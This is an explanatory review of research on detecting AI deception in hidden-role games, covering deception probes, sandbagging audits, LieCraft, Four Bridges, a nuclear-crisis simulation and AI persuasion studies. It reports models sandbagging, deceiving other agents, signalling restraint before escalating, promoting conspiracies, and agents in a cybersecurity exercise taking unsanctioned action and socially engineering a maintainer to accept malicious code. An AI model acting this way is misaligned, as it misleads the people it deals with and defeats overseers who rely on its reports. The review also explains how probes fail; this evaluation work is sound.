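The agents in this test ran on Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't see. The researchers ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to its activations. This makes probes usable on closed models, but they then work more like text classifiers, because the second model can't represent a plan that left no sign in the transcript.

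*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Deception-probe scores were strongly raised for a sandbagging model called Cedar across many tests. For another model, Oak, the scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had received the password that unlocked its full ability. The investigators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, so they did not use a correct signal on Cedar.

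The probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive when it played tic-tac-toe correctly than when it blundered on purpose. They had detected something about the model's general condition but not its individual deceptive acts, a limitation that is especially relevant to hidden-role games.

### Deception or only the deceptive role?

In Among Us, a probe could appear to detect lies when it detects only the Impostor role. An Impostor's prompt states its role, so its activations may reflect that role even when it is telling the truth.

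Suppose Impostors make 60 false statements and 40 true ones, while crewmates make 100 true ones. A probe that scores every Impostor statement 1 and every crewmate statement 0 detects only the speaker's role. Each lie still outscores 100 of the 140 true statements and ties with the other 40. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (100 + 20) / 140, or 0.86. Among the Impostors' statements alone, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

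A proper test therefore needs true and false statements from both roles.

| | Impostor lies | Impostor tells the truth | Crewmate lies | Crewmate tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe that detects lying | High | Low | High | Low |
| A probe that detects the role | High | High | Low | Low |

*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides a test set with this design, containing 6,464 statements from Among Us games between seven models. A judge model compared each statement with what the speaker knew, and the researchers kept only statements that received the same verdict in two passes. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers created all 1,616 crewmate lies by replaying game situations with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood.

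That instruction creates a new ambiguity, because a probe might detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. Giving some speakers an equally specific instruction to say something true would help separate the two. The set also leaves out statements that mislead without a false claim, so it can't test a probe on withholding or equivocation, which made up nearly all the deception that Milkowski and Weninger found in their version of the game.

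The simple training questions carry a similar risk. An instruction to pretend to be a dishonest model both assigns a role and asks for false answers, so a probe could learn to detect either. Impostors in Among Us also receive a role, so good transfer to the game doesn't show which one the probe learned. The evidence so far shows that probes often respond to something that accompanies deception, but not that they detect individual deceptive statements.

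A probe is useful to researchers who study games only if it detects deception rather than a player's role, because the game engine already records every role. Another check is possible in Blood on the Clocktower, where the game can give good players false information. If a probe responds to deception, its score should stay low when a good player repeats that information in good faith.

| Evidence | Access needed | Signal | Main error |
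|---|---|---|---|
| Words compared with actions | Game log | A broken promise or a claim that the record contradicts | Counts a changed mind as a lie, and misses plans that match the agent's words |
| Classifier trained on tactics | Public transcript, usually with votes and results, and labelled games for training | Patterns in what players argue and leave out | Learns how the training text was written and transfers poorly |
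| Changes in other players' beliefs | Ability to question agents privately before and after a discussion | Suspicion that falls after a guilty player speaks | Credits or blames the speaker for changes that other evidence caused |
| Linear probe | Activations from the agent's own model, or from another model that processes the transcript | A pattern of activations associated with deception | Detects the deceptive role or an instruction to lie |

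## Judging what a game result says about manipulation outside games

A probe tested on Among Us may detect the Impostor role instead of lying. Results from whole games are similarly ambiguous, because a model that lies as the Mafia may have a tendency to lie or may only be playing the role its prompt assigned. Much of the disagreement about this arises because some researchers want to know whether a model tends to manipulate people, while others want to know whether someone could use it to do so.

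### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the best case for treating such lies as acting. They argue that a language model continues text plausibly, so it plays whatever character the text describes, whether a helpful assistant or a liar. In their view, the model has no beliefs or intentions of its own behind these characters, so it can't literally deceive anyone. On this view, the plan against Iris in the Mafia game belongs to Vera, a character created by the prompt, and a different prompt would have made the same model play an honest villager.

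The rules of the game strengthen this objection. Everyone at the table expects the Mafia to lie, and we don't call a person dishonest for bluffing well at poker. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff et al., 2026) refers to the "magic circle", a term from game design for a space where players suspend ordinary social rules. A model that recognises it is playing a game might lie only in games.

But people who want to manipulate others can write prompts too. A fraudster who gives an agent a friendly persona and a secret goal needs only a model that plays the part well, even if it doesn't tend to deceive without such a prompt. Shanahan and colleagues accept this point, writing that it would be "little consolation" to someone who had sent money to a fraudulent account to learn that the agent was only playing a role. For questions about misuse, assigning the deceptive role makes a game more realistic, because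 a fraudster would assign it too.

For misuse, a skilled model would also have to adopt the persona when its target is a real person, and its methods would have to work on people as well as on other models.

| Claim | Does winning as an assigned Mafia player support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can hide a plan | Yes, from the kinds of opponents in the test | Games against people and unfamiliar models |
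| Someone could use it to manipulate people | Partly | Whether it accepts such a persona outside a game, and whether people are misled |
| It tends to manipulate without instructions | No | Situations in which it can choose honesty |
| It does not tend to manipulate | No, and losing doesn't support this either | The same situations, under varied conditions |

Researchers can partly test how deeply a model adopts a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas such as Darwin and tested them on claims that the person would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a substance called the aether carries light. A Llama model fine-tuned on a persona asserted these falsehoods but often backed down when challenged, and the readings of truth probes barely changed.

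The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that follows training on narrow, harmful material. One of these models stood by its false claims about half the time, and its probe readings shifted much more. The explanation that a model is only role-playing may therefore fit a model with a light persona better than one trained more deeply. But these tests concern beliefs about facts, and a model could keep accurate beliefs while carrying out a hostile plan.

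### Letting the model choose

*LieCraft* addresses the role-play objection by letting players choose their roles. Five players play three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps it, or a defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn what everyone chose, while cooperators know only their own role. The players then play cards from a shared hand, discuss the results and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators may accuse someone. Even honest players sometimes have to play harmful cards, so a defector can blame sabotage on bad luck.

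Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions of the game with the same mechanics and different settings. One is a fantasy quest. In others, the players might ration hospital care unfairly or deny insurance claims for profit. They ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, and the table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Average of all ten settings |
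|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 20% |

Nine of the 12 models cooperated less in Fantasy than their own average, which gives some support to the magic circle. But a realistic setting did not reliably make models more honest. Averaged over the 12 models, cooperation was lowest in Finance, at 54%, compared with 60% in Fantasy and 72% overall. Gemma3-27B's cooperation was 15% in Finance and 100% in Insurance under the same rules, so its 53% average doesn't describe its behavior in either setting.

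Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least often but was the most successful saboteur when it did. A game that assigned it the saboteur role would have measured this skill but not how rarely it chose to defect. If every setting involved the same number of choices, about 93% of Claude's defections came from two settings, Fantasy and Criminal, so the evidence of its skill is also narrow. The Criminal setting reverses the usual ethics, because cooperators finish a criminal job and defectors give way to undercover police. Some of Claude's "defections" may therefore have been the more ethical choice.

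The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only reward settings in which, by their calculation, a defector could expect 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator. A model that defected may simply have followed the incentive. Claude's cooperation, which meant giving up points, is arguably better evidence of a disposition than Gemini's defection.

The test most relevant to misuse used open-weight models whose refusal behavior the researchers had removed. The Gemma and DeepSeek versions defected considerably more often, while the Qwen and Llama versions changed less. The altered models were also worse at achieving their goals, so removing a model's safeguards may make it manipulate more readily but less effectively.

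*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) assigns no hostile role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that costs a point. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. It can earn the full 2 points either by keeping this secret or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where.

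Each of eight frontier models was the informed agent in 49 games. By the researchers' definition, these agents behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Deception seems to have brought little advantage, because the informed agent ended up alone with food in 91% of games, and that rate varied little with its behavior.

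This result is much better evidence of a tendency to deceive than a win as the Mafia, but it depends on a broad definition of deception. Grok mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put someone else in the death room (69% of its games), which a stricter definition might not count. The prompt also tells agents to maximise their scores and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret.

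Telling all the agents in the prompt that one of them knew which room was the death room cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42 out of 392. In 39 of those, the informed agent denied knowing anything. The warning discouraged silence, but it led some agents that still hid their knowledge to lie. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 5. A measured tendency therefore describes a model in a particular situation, and a report should specify both.

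### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested whether models' public signals matched their actions in a more serious setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose both a private action and a public signal of what it would do. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time.

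The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time on average. Claude's pattern was the most striking:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning is consistent with this interpretation. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own summary of the study, quotes a passage in which Claude expects its opponent to count on restraint and writes that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

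The table probably exaggerates the pattern because it groups turns by the action taken. If a model chose its signal and its action separately and at random from three levels, two-thirds of its high-level actions would exceed its signals and none of its low-level actions would, even with no strategy. But Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, and random choice would match only about a third, so Claude may well have had a strategy too. Grouping the turns by signal would show how far an opponent could trust each kind of signal.

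Another problem is that accidents in the simulation sometimes replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. In one game, after many turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 signalled level 725 and chose level 725, but an accident raised the action to level 1,000, a full nuclear exchange. The paper reports the accident but still presents the episode as the exploitation of a reputation for restraint. An analyst who compared only the signal with the outcome would have recorded a deception that did not happen on that turn.

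The role-play objection applies to these games too, because people expect national leaders to bluff. The prompts gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", it may have been repeating the persona it was given. The study does show that announcements and actions differ in a longer and more serious simulation, as they do in simple payoff games.

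It also shows that testing under one set of conditions can mislead. GPT-5.2 was restrained and won none of its games without a deadline, but it escalated much further and won 75% of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the whole cause. Still, a researcher who had seen only the games without deadlines would have reported a much more restrained model.

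### Influence on real people

In all these studies, the targets were other models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how AI influences people in dozens of experiments with more than 80,000 participants. A main conclusion of its review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), is that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

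There is strong evidence that AI systems can persuade people outside games. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

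The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

An agent can persuade people without deceiving them. For example, an AI that raises money for a charity can be open about its aim. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. The persuasion results show how much an agent can influence people, but not whether an agent with a hidden hostile persona would keep it out of its messages, whether its private reasoning would reveal the persona, or whether people would notice.

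The closest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The prompts allowed the model to lie. Models arguing for the conspiracy substantially increased belief in it, and participants rated them as more informative and collaborative than models arguing against it. Participants' impressions would therefore have been a misleading guide to the model's honesty.

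This supports the misuse argument because the model followed an assigned goal and real people changed their minds. It also supports the qualification about accepting the persona. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and other models were much less effective at promoting them when told to use only accurate information. A high deception score in a game doesn't show that a model would accept such a task.

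Researchers also dispute whether lab results carry over to everyday life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't yet extend outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if it did, we should see its effects by now, and that we don't. That is a good reason to doubt claims of mass persuasion, but weaker evidence against covert manipulation of individuals, which would be harder to observe.

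In one incident, an agent tried to influence a real person without having been given a deceptive role in a game. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a 2026 cybersecurity exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). AISI's review describes a model using social engineering to try to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately disabled some safety filters, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The incident also doesn't show whether game scores can predict such behavior. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same models' game scores with their behavior in ordinary tasks.

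### Who can see what

Researchers who study deception games can usually see every prompt and message, and often the agents' private reasoning. Outside games, this evidence is split between several parties.

| Party | What it can see | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The messages sent to them | Whether claims are false or inconsistent |
| Platform | An agent's messages to many people | Whether the agent tells them different stories |
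| Deployer | The persona prompt, the messages and any reasoning the provider returns | Whether the instructions contain a hidden goal |
| Model provider | Requests to its own service, and possibly the full reasoning and activations | Whether the reasoning contains a plan |

*MafiaPersona* compares speech with hidden traces, so a platform that sees only messages can't run the same test. Providers may have the best evidence, but they may also limit what they keep or inspect for privacy reasons. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer sees nothing, and the person who wrote the hostile persona may be the only one with the prompt and the reasoning.

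Besides scoring tone, recipients and platforms can check whether an agent tells different listeners different stories. Shanahan and colleagues describe an agent told to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The agent has to mislead each buyer about a different fact, so one person who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose it. This test requires no access to the agent's reasoning, but it works only if the agent adapts its story to the listener.

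### When manipulative agents are rare

Detectors that work well in games can also fail outside them simply because manipulative agents are much rarer there. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of manipulative agents while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Manipulative agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
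| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged agents, or about 1.6%, are manipulative. In a seven-player game with two Mafia, about 86% of the players flagged by the same detector would be Mafia: (2 × 0.80) / (2 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.05).

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, researchers would have to test it on about 3,700 honest agents to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.08%.

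A second check on the flagged agents helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would leave 64 manipulative agents and about 250 honest ones, so about 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two classifiers reading the same messages would probably share many errors, so a better second check would use other evidence, such as the agent's prompt or a log of its actions. A flag from the first detector is a reason to investigate further but is far too weak to justify an accusation.

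### What a report should state

Before a report says that an agent is or is not hiding its intent, it should state:

- What counts as hiding intent, and whether silence counts. In *Four Bridges*, this choice largely determines Grok's result.
- The exact model and prompts, including whether they assign, allow or mention deception and whether the agent could have succeeded honestly.
- Which records the researchers used, how they obtained any private reasoning, and whether it was complete.
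- What the agent was compared with, such as the same model with a neutral persona or in an honest role.
- Who or what labelled the text, whether they knew the roles, and how well they agreed with people. Casey and colleagues used three judge models that did not know the roles, and human annotators chose the same category 85% of the time on a sample of 24 games.
- How many independent games the result rests on, and how uncertain it is. An agent that never deceives in 49 games could still have a true rate of about 7%.
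- The false-alarm rate of any detector, and how common manipulative agents are likely to be where people will use it.
- Whether the claim is about skill, a tendency or an effect on people, and which conditions the researchers tested.
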